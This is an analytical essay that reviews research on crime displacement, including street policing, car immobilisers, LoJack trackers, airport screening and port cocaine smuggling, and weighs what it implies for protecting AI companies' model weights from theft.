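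If this explanation is right, it is bad for AI companies, because the people who steal from them have lasting motives. But simple displacement does not easily explain the Bogotá numbers. The per-street estimates imply that the programmes prevented only about 40 property crimes on the treated streets, while about 1,000 extra ones occurred nearby. Thieves who moved may have had to steal more often to take as much, but 25 times as often is implausible. Much of the apparent increase is probably due to chance or some other cause. It also depends on the method, since the estimated effect of patrols on crime in neighbouring streets changed from a small increase to a small decrease when the researchers counted how many treated streets were nearby, instead of asking whether there were any. The experiment is good evidence that the patrols did not reduce crime much across the city, but weaker evidence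 that they moved it.

Reported crime fell much more on the 75 streets that received both programmes, by 57% in the working paper and 45.6% in the published results, according to *Micro Places*, a summary from CEBCP, a research centre on crime policy. Blattman and colleagues treat this result with caution because these streets were few and began with more crime than the others.

A trial in Medellín, Colombia, gave a different result for car theft. Researchers randomly assigned 384 of 967 high-crime street segments to get extra patrols for six months. *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment* reports no displacement. It estimates that car thefts fell by about 11% across the city, and that they also fell on nearby high-crime streets that got no extra patrols. Car thieves' motives are presumably as lasting as other thieves', so a lasting motive doesn't always lead to displacement.

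### What the reviews found

The claim that displacement is rare comes mainly from reviews of many smaller studies. John Eck published an early one in 1993, a year before Hesseling's. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which reduces opportunities for crime with measures such as better locks, cameras and street closures. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covers evaluations of police work aimed at particular places. The most recent of these, by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers peer-reviewed studies of any measure meant to deter crime, up to March 2021.

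| Review | What it counted | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eck | 33 studies | 9% (only if substantial) | Not reported |
| Hesseling | 55 studies | 60% | 11% |
| Guerette and Bowers | 574 observations from 102 evaluations | 26% | 27% |
| Bowers and colleagues | 44 studies | 39% | 43% |
| CREST | 69 studies for displacement, 33 for diffusion | 55% (38 studies) | 91% (30 studies) |

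Displacement can look rare or common depending on whether one quotes the 9% or the 60% figure from this table. The reviews cover many of the same studies, so most of the difference must come from how the reviewers counted.

The reviews' displacement rates differ partly because of what each review counted as displacement. Eck's 9% includes only studies that found a substantial amount, while Hesseling's 60% includes studies that found any at all. The rates also depend on whether a review counted studies or observations. Guerette and Bowers counted observations, and one evaluation could supply several, for example by looking at burglary and car theft in two neighbouring areas. Their evaluations averaged between five and six observations each. If each observation independently had a 26% chance of showing displacement, about 80% of evaluations would show it at least once. Observations from the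 same evaluation are not independent, so the real share would be lower, but counting studies will still give a higher rate than counting observations. CREST counted studies and accepted "some form of displacement" of any type.

The rates for diffusion differ mainly because many researchers never look for it. Bowers and colleagues found that 43% of their studies reported diffusion and 5% reported none, while most of the other 52% had not examined it. Among the studies that reported a result either way, the rate is about 90%, almost the same as CREST's 91%. CREST concludes from its figures that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but the comparison isn't fair because more than twice as many studies examined displacement as diffusion, and researchers may be more likely to discuss diffusion when they have already seen crime fall nearby.

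### How much crime moves

Counts of studies also don't measure how much crime moved. Reviewers estimate that by combining effect sizes in a meta-analysis, which Bowers and colleagues could do for 16 of their 44 studies. For each area they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the change in crime there with the change in a control area. A ratio above 1 means crime fell relative to the control area. In the earlier example, if crime in the control area held steady, the ratio would be 100/60, or 1.67, for the treated area and 100/110, or 0.91, for its neighbour.

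Some studies reported several results, so the team calculated a best case and a worst case. In the treated areas, the average ratio was 1.39 in the best case and 1.15 in the worst, or crime 28% and 13% below the expected level. In the neighbouring areas, it was 1.14 and 1.04, or crime 12% and 4% below the expected level, though the worst-case figure was not statistically significant. On average, the neighbouring areas were no worse off and may have benefited slightly.

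Other meta-analyses had similar results. In 2012 Anthony Braga and colleagues found a small but statistically significant diffusion of benefits across 13 studies of policing at crime hot spots. Guerette and Bowers concluded from the 13 evaluations they reviewed that had enough data that displacement, when it occurred, was usually smaller than the gain.

Most researchers checked for displacement only within a few blocks of the treated streets, and offenders might have moved farther away. Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reviewed 43 studies of areas larger than hot spots and combined the results of 20. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall. This makes it less likely that earlier researchers missed displacement just because they looked too close by.

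Blattman and colleagues doubt that these averages are as precise as they look. The typical study of hot-spot policing has fewer than 30 treated places. Yet in one meta-analysis by Braga's group, eight of the 13 estimates for neighbouring areas had p-values below 0.001, and the much larger Bogotá experiment never reached that precision. Blattman's team suspects that many of the original studies understated their margins of error, and thinks the true range probably includes large effects in both directions.

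The designs are often weak as well. Of the 44 studies that Bowers and colleagues reviewed, 25 had no control area and only five used random assignment. When crime is falling everywhere, a study without a control area will find diffusion even if the policing had no effect. The 16 studies in the meta-analysis all had control areas, and five were randomised, so the meta-analysis deserves more weight than the counts.

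### Why offenders often stay put

The British criminologist Nick Tilley used a thought experiment to argue that security prevents some crime and doesn't just move it. Almost everyone would agree that crime would rise if we all removed our locks, alarms and guards. It wouldn't rise if offenders had a fixed appetite for crime and always found another target. But the argument concerns security everywhere, so we can't use it to work out how much crime a homeowner prevents by fitting a better lock when his neighbours do nothing.

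For many offenders, another crime isn't worth the effort of moving. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The 43% figure rests only on the burglars' own predictions, but it would put D a little below the share of bank robberies that moved to other branches in Italy.

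Offenders also prefer places they know. Around his home, his work and the routes between them, a burglar learns which houses are empty and which streets offer a quick way out. Elsewhere he has to learn this again, at greater risk of getting caught. Eck therefore suggested that displacement becomes less likely the further an offender would have to go from familiar places. Some places are also hard to replace. A street with many cheque-cashing shops attracts robbers because people there carry cash, and the next street may have no such shops.

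Some offenders even avoid targets that nobody has secured. During a burglary prevention scheme in Liverpool, nearby homes that received no extra security also had fewer burglaries. Studies of such schemes have found that this benefit is largest just outside the treated area and shrinks with distance. This may be because burglars overestimate how far the scheme reaches, but are less likely to make that mistake on more distant streets.

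Security works less well when offenders expect it to end. CREST found that displacement to other times typically occurred when offenders regarded extra patrols as temporary. Those offenders could wait for the patrols to end, and a thief could do the same if an AI company strengthened its monitoring only for the weeks around a model's release.

### Does this apply to AI theft?

Most of this research concerns crime that moves from one street to another. For an AI company, it matters more whether thieves turn to another organisation, method or kind of offender. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American organisation that publishes guides for police, breaks down the results of Guerette and Bowers by type:

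| Type of displacement | Examinations | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Crime type | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Researchers looked for target displacement in only 14% of the examinations, but when they did, they found it more often than spatial displacement. Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the spatial examinations. In the other four types combined, researchers found displacement in 28% of examinations and diffusion in 17%. The reassuring overall result, that the two are equally common, therefore depends on studies of crime moving between places.

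These figures make it hard to argue from the street studies that thieves who fail at one AI company will rarely try another. They don't prove that target displacement is the greater danger, however. Researchers found no target displacement in the remaining two thirds of examinations, and they may look for it mainly when they already suspect it, which would raise the rate. The table also doesn't show how many crimes moved.

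CREST found even less evidence on the types of displacement that matter here. Of the 38 studies that found some displacement, 28 found spatial displacement and one found target displacement. In that study, residents marked their property to make it harder for thieves to sell, and burglaries fell in homes but rose in businesses. Two studies of stronger doors and similar protection found that burglars changed their methods. Only one study found perpetrator displacement, at the port of Rotterdam, where employees became involved in cocaine smuggling after security improved.

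Another problem is that follow-up periods in this literature are generally short. The extra patrols lasted eight months in Bogotá and six in Medellín. A burglar can find another street in that time, but an intelligence service might need longer to recruit an employee at a supplier, and the theft might not be discovered for years. A study of AI companies that stopped after eight months could miss most of the displacement.

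The largest difference between street crime and attacks on AI companies is in the offenders. Most of those in the street studies lived locally and took opportunities as they found them. Some criminals who attack AI companies are also opportunistic. A hacker who tries one known trick on thousands of systems may stop when it fails, or may never notice that a particular company has blocked him. The reviews are a reasonable guide to attackers like him, and the leading lab's defences probably send few of them to other targets.

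The reasons street offenders do not move to new targets apply less to a well-funded group with orders to get a particular technology. It has staff for the extra work and can study an unfamiliar organisation before attacking it. Distance hardly matters on a computer network, and a method that works against one company may work against another that uses the same software. The group is also less likely to overestimate how far the leading lab's defences extend, because it can test the suppliers' defences itself.

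Substitute targets may be scarcer in AI than in street crime. A robber can find other people who carry cash, but only one lab has the most capable model. Securing that lab may divert few spies to other targets, though it wouldn't stop them from trying other routes to the same model.

Nobody can yet calculate a displacement quotient for AI companies, because the companies rarely publish counts of attempted thefts and don't know about every attempt. Even complete counts would be small, and researchers studying Bogotá, who had police data for nearly 137,000 streets, could not tell whether the programmes there had increased or reduced crime.

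## Natural experiments with car security

Researchers have a nearly complete count of car thefts, but not of thefts from AI companies. Owners in England and Wales report more than 90% of vehicle thefts to the police, most likely because their insurers require it, according to *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a study published by the British Home Office. Since the 1960s, governments and manufacturers have also repeatedly protected some cars and left others as they were. Economists call such changes natural experiments because they create groups to compare without a planned trial. These changes are the closest measured parallel to securing one AI company but not its suppliers or rivals.

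### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

A steering lock keeps the wheel from turning when the key is out of the ignition. In July 1961 West Germany became the first country to require anti-theft devices in vehicles, and manufacturers there chose steering locks. The rule covered every new car and new motorcycle that could reach 25 km/h, and older vehicles of the same kinds needed a device by the end of June 1962. Webb (1994) found in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* that vehicle thefts in 1963, the first full year of complete coverage, were 20% lower than in 1960.

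British researchers had earlier reported that car thefts fell by 63% over the same period. That figure was wrong because the German police included motorcycles in their count in 1960 but not in 1963, which exaggerated the fall. Webb's figure of 20% includes motorcycles in both years. The fall in thefts of cars alone is unknown because the police published no separate count before 1963.

By 1970 the number of thefts was back to its old level, but there were also many more vehicles. The risk to each vehicle fell for about six years and then stayed level through the 1970s, while the risk to cars kept falling. Thieves increasingly took mopeds and motorcycles, which made up 70% of vehicle thefts by 1980. The slowest mopeds were exempt from the rule, and a thief can lift the front wheel of a locked motorcycle and push it away. Webb sees this shift as displacement, although it took almost two decades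 and probably had other causes too.

Moped thefts then fell steeply in the 1980s, after West Germany introduced penalties for riding without a helmet, which meant thieves had to bring one. Webb saw no sign that thieves went back to cars. Morgan and colleagues mention some evidence of a shift to cars and possibly bicycles, but the shift was much smaller than the fall in motorcycle thefts.

In Britain, under a voluntary agreement with the government, manufacturers put steering locks in new models from 1970 and in all new cars from 1971, but nobody had to fit them to cars already on the road. In a sample that Webb cites, new cars' share of vehicle thefts fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. Over the same period, the risk to older cars nearly doubled and total thefts nationwide rose by 42%.

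Most of the increase in thefts of older cars must have come from general growth in car theft, rather than from locks pushing thieves away from new cars. Applying the sample's shares to the national total gives a rough estimate. For every 100 thefts in 1969, about 21 were of new cars and 79 of older ones. By 1973 there were 142 thefts, about 7 of new cars and 135 of older ones. If new cars had kept their 1969 share, thieves would have taken about 30 of them, or 23 more than they did. Even if thieves took an older car in place of each of those 23, that would account for only about two fifths of the 56 extra thefts of older cars.

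The British figures are therefore consistent with complete displacement but don't prove it. Thieves had plenty of other cars to steal, since only 37% of cars in London had steering locks in 1973. The theft rate in England and Wales roughly levelled off after 1980, by which time researchers had expected 81% of cars to have steering locks.

### Immobilisers in seven countries

Thieves eventually learned to defeat steering locks. When researchers interviewed car thieves in Manchester in the early 1990s, a fifth said they could get into a car and drive it away within 30 seconds. By then manufacturers had begun to fit electronic immobilisers, which prevent the engine from starting unless the car detects the right key. The European Union required them in new cars from 1998, Australia from 2001 and Canada from 2007, but the United States never required them.

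Morgan and colleagues estimated when half of all vehicles in each of seven countries had an immobiliser. Reaching that point took eight to 14 years from the first models, because countries mostly waited for drivers to replace their old cars. They then compared the change in vehicle thefts over the five years before that date with the change over the five years after it. They did the same for burglary, as a rough guide to trends in other theft.

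| Country | Half of vehicles protected | Vehicle thefts, five years before | Vehicle thefts, five years after | Burglaries, five years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% | −29% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% | −33% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% | +5% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% | −16% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% | −40% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% | −4% |
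| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% | −24% |

Before half of vehicles had immobilisers, vehicle thefts were rising in some countries and falling in others. Afterwards they fell by about 40% in all of these countries, though the fall came later in North America, where immobilisers spread more slowly. The evidence that immobilisers caused the fall is strongest for the Netherlands and the United States, where vehicle thefts dropped while burglaries hardly changed. It is weak for Scotland, where thefts had already been falling almost as fast and burglaries fell just as much. Burglaries also fell sharply in Australia, where the number of heroin users had recently halved, which could explain part of the decline in both crimes.

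Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the total fall in vehicle thefts in England and Wales to immobilisers. They are cautious because they had no control group and because thefts peaked in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had immobilisers. In the following years thefts fell for cars with and without good security, along with most other crime. The researchers discuss the recovery from recession, changes in heroin use and a growing prison population as other possible reasons.

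The 50% mark is a convenient point for comparison, and the researchers did not estimate what share of cars must have immobilisers before displacement stops. The seven countries reached 50% on only two dates, and four of them were under the same European law, so they don't provide seven independent tests. The results suggest that protecting a minority of targets may have little visible effect on total thefts. Australian thefts kept rising until 2001, even though almost half the country's cars had immobilisers by 2000, and thieves there preferred cars 10 to 20 years old.

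Some thieves changed their method instead of their target. In the national crime survey for England and Wales, offenders used a key in 9% of vehicle thefts in 1995 and in 46% in 2013/14. Some got the keys by burgling or robbing the owner, which does more harm than taking an empty car from the street. This is malign tactical displacement. But recorded vehicle thefts fell by about 85% over the same period, so the number of thefts with keys may not have risen. That comparison is uncertain because the police count a car taken during a burglary as a burglary, not a vehicle theft. Immobilisers seem to have stopped most casual thieves and left a small group willing to burgle or rob owners for their keys.

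### Faster coverage

Western Australia tried to avoid waiting years for old cars to disappear. It subsidised immobilisers for existing cars from 1997, but too few owners took up the offer. From 1999 it required them in all new cars and in any car less than 25 years old that changed hands. By 2009 thefts in the state had fallen 64% from their peak, while thefts in Australia as a whole took until 2013 to fall 62%. By 2008 the cars stolen most often in Western Australia were less than five years old, compared with 15 to 19 years old nationally, so thieves had apparently run short of old cars that were easy to steal. The comparison is imperfect because thefts in the state may have started falling in 1995, before the subsidies.

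Protection spread much faster among mobile phones. In September 2013 Apple released an update with an activation lock, which makes a stolen iPhone hard to use or resell, and almost 80% of iPhones had the update within three months. Thefts from the person in England and Wales rose by 7% in the year before the release and fell by 24% in the year after. Morgan and colleagues point out that nobody had yet checked whether thieves took other belongings instead, but there was no obvious rise in other types of theft.

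An AI company can similarly fix a software flaw on thousands of machines in days. Replacing insecure hardware or rebuilding a data centre takes much longer. In the meantime, anyone who holds the same secrets and is slower to improve security will be a relatively more attractive target.

### How many thefts moved to older cars?

National theft totals don't show whether thieves gave up or switched to older cars. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) offers better evidence, using Dutch records of thefts from 1995 to 2008 for 24 car models. Immobilisers became standard on each model at some point between 1995 and 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard compared cars of the same model built before and after the change, allowing for the car's age and the year of the theft.

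The immobiliser cut the risk of theft by 72%. Once protected versions were on sale, the risk to older cars without an immobiliser rose by about 26%, although this estimate is imprecise. If protected and unprotected cars were equally numerous and would each have had 100 thefts, thefts of protected cars would fall to 28 and thefts of unprotected cars would rise to 126, reducing the total from 200 to 154. The 26 extra thefts are about 36% of the 72 prevented, so D is about 0.36 if each displaced thief steals one car. The published version, *The engine immobiliser*, puts the net reduction in car theft at 40%, compared with 46% in the working paper. Fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each prevented one theft.

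Drivers who had not yet replaced their cars faced a higher risk of theft, which offset some of this improvement. Cars built just before the change may have been an exception, since their theft rate was lower than that of earlier ones. They looked almost the same as protected cars, and thieves may have avoided both. Thieves could recognise older cars more easily, because Dutch number plates indicate when a car was registered and new designs had replaced some models. Van Ours and Vollaard lacked the data to test this explanation, but it fits the idea that unprotected owners benefit when thieves can't tell who has protection.

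### When the most-stolen make is protected first

General Motors is the case most like securing a leading AI company. In 1985 it made eight of the ten new car models with the highest theft rates in the United States, and 54% of new vehicles stolen that year were GM vehicles. From 1986 it fitted an early immobiliser, starting with its most-stolen models. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) compares these cars with similar American models that did not get the device. Annual thefts of the protected models fell from an average of 9.5 per 1,000 cars in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95. The rate for the comparison models hardly changed, from 4.5 to 4.3.

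Ford protected its most-stolen cars soon afterwards, and theft rates for Chryslers and Hondas rose. By 1994, five of the ten models with the highest theft rates were Chryslers. Farrell thinks thieves had probably moved to the next-easiest targets, and that Honda then improved its security because its cars were being stolen more. If so, protecting the leader first put pressure on its competitors to catch up, although more of their customers' cars were stolen in the meantime.

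The data give reason to doubt that many thieves switched makes. The comparison models included obvious alternatives to the protected cars, such as the Ford Mustang, and their combined theft rate stayed level. Another factor might have lowered that rate while displaced thieves raised it, but the data show no sign of a large shift. The records also cover only cars stolen in the year they were made, so they would miss a thief who gave up on a new Chevrolet Camaro and took a five-year-old one. Thefts of new vehicles began to fall three years before thefts of vehicles of all ages. This could mean that some thieves moved to older cars, or only that security took time to spread.

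Farrell disputes the Home Office timing. He argues that immobilisers appeared in the mid-1980s, first in the cars thieves wanted most, so they could reduce theft while most vehicles still had none. He also credits immobilisers with the whole American decline in car theft, about 80% between 1990 and 2020. His comparison can't support that claim, because it shows a large effect on particular models but doesn't account for what else was reducing crime. His point about priorities is still a useful correction to the 50% mark, because protecting the tenth of cars that attracts most of the thieves can prevent more thefts than protecting half of all cars.

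More recent thefts of Hyundais and Kias show how long a gap in coverage can go unnoticed. Both companies kept selling many cars without immobilisers in the United States, and thefts of these cars surged after videos of a simple way to start them spread on social media in 2021 and 2022. The surge isn't by itself evidence of displacement, because it followed the spread of a method rather than an improvement in other cars. But it shows that a badly protected company may have few thefts only because thieves haven't yet learned how easy it is to rob.

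### Hidden and visible trackers

LoJack is a car tracker that sends a signal leading the police to the car after the owner reports a theft. Companies have sold it as visible protection in Mexico and as hidden protection in the United States, where cars with LoJack carried no sticker, so thieves could not tell which ones had it.

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack trackers arrived and more modestly in the rest of the state. Other crimes hardly changed, so there was no sign that car thieves had taken up burglary or robbery instead. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that every three trackers installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Thefts fell by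 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, though these are total changes since LoJack arrived and may have other causes.

These effects are surprisingly large for a device that was in fewer than 2% of registered vehicles after a typical five years on the market. One explanation is that a few thieves steal many cars. If 2% of cars have a tracker, a thief who steals one car at random has a 2% chance of taking one with a tracker, and a thief who steals 50 has a 64% chance of taking at least one. A workshop that strips hundreds of stolen cars for parts is almost certain to receive one. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops.

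Tracker buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit, and most of it went to other people in the area. A tracker doesn't make its owner's car any less likely to be stolen than the one parked next to it, and an insured owner gains little from getting the car back. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the benefit to society of one more tracker was as much as 15 times its cost in high-crime areas, but few people bought one, as Shavell's model predicts for hidden protection.

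Morgan and colleagues checked whether LoJack could have caused the wider fall in American car theft, and found mixed evidence. In Boston, car thefts fell from 1986, when LoJack was introduced, while violent crime kept rising. But in Miami thefts kept rising for several years after LoJack arrived, and in New York they had already been falling for three years. In four of the ten states with LoJack, thefts peaked before it went on sale. The tracker may well have worked in some cities without being the main reason for the national trend.

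In Mexico, Ford had an exclusive agreement to install LoJack in certain new models in four states, at no charge to buyers, beginning with one model in one state in 2001. Its dealers advertised this heavily, and thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' records to estimate how theft changed for four groups of cars. The margins of error in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

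| Group of cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 | ±4 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 | ±10 |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 | ±463 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | ±96 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%. The 22 additional thefts of the same models in other states offset 18% of that reduction and raised the risk for owners there by about half. The increase was largest in the states closest to the protected ones, where the risk more than doubled. Gonzalez-Navarro argues that dealers in stolen parts need parts for a specific model, so their thieves went to the nearest place where that model was still easy to steal.

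He found no clear evidence that thieves turned to other models, but the margins of error for those models are large compared with the 119 thefts that LoJack prevented. The data can't rule out that all 119 moved to other models in the same states, although the best estimate is that thefts of those models fell. The 18% is therefore a good estimate of how much theft moved to the same models in other states, but a less reliable estimate of total displacement.

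This is an imperfect test of visibility because the countries differ, with Mexican thieves often taking cars at gunpoint, and because the two studies measured different things. Still, as economic theory predicts, hidden trackers helped other owners and advertised ones harmed some of them. The LoJack results also suggest that partial protection can deter theft. LoJack was free for a year, after which only 60% of owners paid to continue, and thieves could not see who had. The reduction in thefts was 51% in the first year and 44% in the second.

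### Where the parallel with AI fails

Cars are numerous and similar, but there are only a few frontier labs, and their models are unequal. The share of labs that are secure therefore means little, because one lab may hold most of what a spy wants. Thieves who wanted a car to drive could accept almost any old one, but a group that wants one particular AI model is more like the buyers of parts in Mexico. The thieves who supplied those buyers looked for the same product where it was less protected, much as a spy might look for the leading lab's weights at its cloud host or an evaluator. If AI thieves behave the same way, securing the leading lab would push theft toward other routes to its secrets more than toward trailing labs.

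A partial reduction is also worth less when a single theft can be enough. If thieves steal half as many cars, about half as many owners lose one. But suppose an intelligence service makes ten independent attempts to copy a model, each with a 10% chance of success. It has a 65% chance of getting the model, and halving the attempts reduces that only to 41%. Police returned 95% of the stolen cars that had LoJack to their owners, but no tracker can reliably recover every copy of a file.

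Hidden protection may also work less well against such a service. LoJack deterred thieves who stole so many cars that they were likely to pick a protected one eventually. Secret alarms at a few AI companies could likewise deter a gang that breaks into hundreds of firms for login details. A spy who needs one model, and has time to study the company that holds it, faces that risk far less often. He is also more like the car thieves who went looking for keys than the casual ones who gave up, and he can use an employee's login as they used keys.

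Protecting only new cars worked in the end because old cars eventually leave the road. Old copies of a model's weights don't wear out, so a copy that a lab left with a contractor before improving its own security remains just as easy to steal until someone deletes it or secures wherever it is stored.

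## Terrorists, smugglers and state spies

Terrorist groups, cocaine smugglers and intelligence services resemble the few car thieves who turned to stealing owners' keys when immobilisers stopped the rest. These groups have money and patience, and they rarely give up after one failure. The evidence about them is weaker than the evidence about street crime, because researchers can't run randomised trials on hijackers, and smugglers and spies hide both their successes and their failures.

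### Hijackers and metal detectors

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler asked what would-be hijackers did instead. They expected terrorists to economise on resources much as businesses do, as Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*. If one kind of attack starts to require more resources, a rational group switches to a similar kind that doesn't.

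Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this on quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type. They combined two statistical techniques. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. Intervention analysis adds a variable for each policy, which is typically 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. With only hijackings (H), kidnappings (K) and metal detectors (M), a simple version would be:

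H this quarter = a + b × H last quarter + c × K last quarter + d × M + error

Here d is the immediate effect of the detectors on hijackings. The lasting effect can be larger, because fewer hijackings in one quarter also predict fewer in the next. If d is −4, b is 0.5 and c is 0, hijackings settle at 8 a quarter below their old level. A second equation predicts kidnappings in the same way, and its coefficient on M shows whether kidnappings rose when the detectors arrived. Enders and Sandler found strong evidence of both substitutes, which are attack types that replace each other, and complements, which rise and fall together.

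| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats | Kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers hold hostages in a building |
| Fortified embassies, in the long run | Sieges | Assassinations |
| President Reagan's "get tough" policy: two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986 | No noticeable lasting effect on attacks against American interests | No noticeable lasting effect |

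Most of these substitutions make sense. Hijackings, kidnappings and sieges all provide hostages to bargain with, so a group that can no longer take a gun onto an aircraft can turn to the other two. Embassy walls protect diplomats only while they are inside, so an assassin can wait for them on the road. A copy of an AI company's weights at an evaluator's office is similarly exposed. The move from sieges to assassinations may also have been malign, since an assassin intends to kill and a hostage-taker often doesn't.

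Whether the policies were worthwhile depends on the size of these changes as well as their direction. If a policy prevents ten hijackings but leads to three more kidnappings, D, the share of blocked attacks that move elsewhere, is 0.3. If it leads to twelve more, the policy has increased the total number of attacks. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had earlier compared four policies, including embassy security and the Libya raid, and judged metal detectors the most successful.

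Later reviewers have been surer that hijackings fell than that other attacks replaced them. Public Safety Canada, Canada's security department, summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. The reviewers accepted that detectors reduce hijackings but wrote only that there "may" be a substitution effect. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Both verdicts probably rest on mostly the same few studies, so they are not independent confirmation. A later study of only the groups that had attacked aviation before 1973 found a mixture of displacement and diffusion of benefits (reductions in attacks beyond the protected targets).

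That narrower approach deals with a weakness in Enders and Sandler's design. Worldwide counts can't show whether the people who carried out the extra kidnappings would otherwise have hijacked aircraft, or whether different groups with different grievances had become more active. The data also cover only about 20 quarters before the detectors, and other things changed at the same time. For example, the United States and Cuba agreed in February 1973 to return or prosecute hijackers, who had often taken refuge in Cuba. Enders and Sandler tested six policies against several types of attack, so a few of the apparent links could be due to chance.

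### Insiders at the port of Rotterdam

The CREST review gives one example of perpetrator displacement, cocaine smuggling by port employees at Rotterdam. The example appears to come from *Getting a foot in the door* (Roks, Bisschop and Staring, 2020). The three criminologists interviewed more than 70 people from companies and public authorities and studied ten police investigations from 2013 to 2017. The police files included wiretaps and interrogations, so they show the smugglers' choices more closely than crime counts do.

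Smugglers often hide cocaine in a legitimate container in Latin America and send people to retrieve it in Rotterdam. Container terminals on the port's seaward side made this harder with gates, guards and cameras. Intruders increasingly turned to the depots that store empty containers, where they could recover cocaine hidden in the containers' frames. Many depots had little security, and some had none. "Who comes to steal an empty container?" asked one interviewee. One depot manager said anyone could enter his site because it had neither of the two security certifications that require a closed site. Another depot stood next to a terminal's refrigerated containers, and intruders regularly cut through the fence between them.

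Smugglers also recruited people who already had access. Port employees or officials were involved in all ten investigations. In one case, a gang paid about €8,000 for an employee's access card. In another, a customs officer kept chosen containers from being inspected for several months for a generous fee. A planner at a terminal learned by email of an inspection and moved a container out of the way, but customs officers found it anyway, with 700 kg of cocaine inside.

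There is some evidence that this was a change. An earlier study of 15 Dutch cases, mostly from the late 1990s, found that smugglers were unlikely to get caught, so they didn't need to bribe customs officers. Better security would give them a reason to start. But Roks and colleagues chose their ten cases on the advice of police and prosecutors, to cover a wide range of smuggling methods, so the cases can't show how common insiders were before or after security improved. The cocaine trade was also growing. Seizures at Rotterdam rose from 19 tonnes in 2018 to almost 34 tonnes in 2019, and a larger trade may need more insiders regardless of security.

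If the interpretation is right, Rotterdam is a case of both tactical and perpetrator displacement. The gangs kept smuggling by paying employees to do what outsiders no longer could. Bribery corrupts officials and exposes workers to threats, which cutting a fence does not. Interviewees often mentioned violence, although only one of the ten files contained a threat. A lab that shuts out hackers gives them a similar reason to approach its staff.

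### From large ports to smaller ones

Smugglers can also switch ports. Cocaine seizures fell sharply at three of Europe's largest ports in 2024, according to *Seaports* (2025), a report by the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA). Agence Europe's *EU drugs agency worried about spread of new synthetic molecules* gives EU-wide totals, which can be used to estimate the change elsewhere in the EU.

| Cocaine seized, in tonnes | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
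|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 45 | 26 | −19 |
| Antwerp | 121 | 44 | −77 |
| Hamburg | 33 | 15 | −18 |
| Rest of the EU, by subtraction | 220 | 245 | +25 |
| EU total | 419 | 330 | −89 |

The rise in seizures elsewhere equalled about 22% of the fall at the three ports. That would be modest displacement, close to the 18% of prevented thefts that moved to other Mexican states after Ford advertised its LoJack trackers. At Vlissingen, a smaller Dutch port near Rotterdam, seizures rose only from 11.3 to 12.6 tonnes (The Brussels Times, *Cocaine seizures fall sharply in the Port of Rotterdam*).

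Seizures are a poor measure of smuggling, however, because they also depend on the share of drugs that the authorities find. Suppose officers consistently find 20% of the cocaine at the three large ports and 5% elsewhere. A fall of 114 tonnes in seizures at the large ports would then mean 570 tonnes less traffic there, and a rise of 25 tonnes elsewhere would mean 500 tonnes more, so displacement would be 88% rather than 22%. The EU total also includes seizures at airports, on roads and inland, so the extra 25 tonnes did not necessarily come through ports.

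The shares may also have changed. Some smugglers seem to have kept using the large ports but hidden their cocaine better or split it into smaller loads. Dutch authorities seized 22 shipments of more than a tonne in 2021 but only eight in 2024, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation. Seizures of less than 100 kg rose from 89 in 2022 to 115 in 2024. The organisation also describes a "waterbed effect", in which pressure on the main ports pushed traffic towards Sweden, Poland, Greece and Türkiye.

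Prices confirm that cocaine did not become scarce. The wholesale price of a kilogram in Belgium and the Netherlands fell to about €15,000 to €16,000 in 2025, from around €25,000 or more in earlier years, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026). Street cocaine also became purer. But world production had more than quadrupled in ten years, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), a United Nations summary. Prices could therefore have fallen even if port security had stopped a lot of cocaine, so they can't show how much of the blocked traffic went elsewhere.

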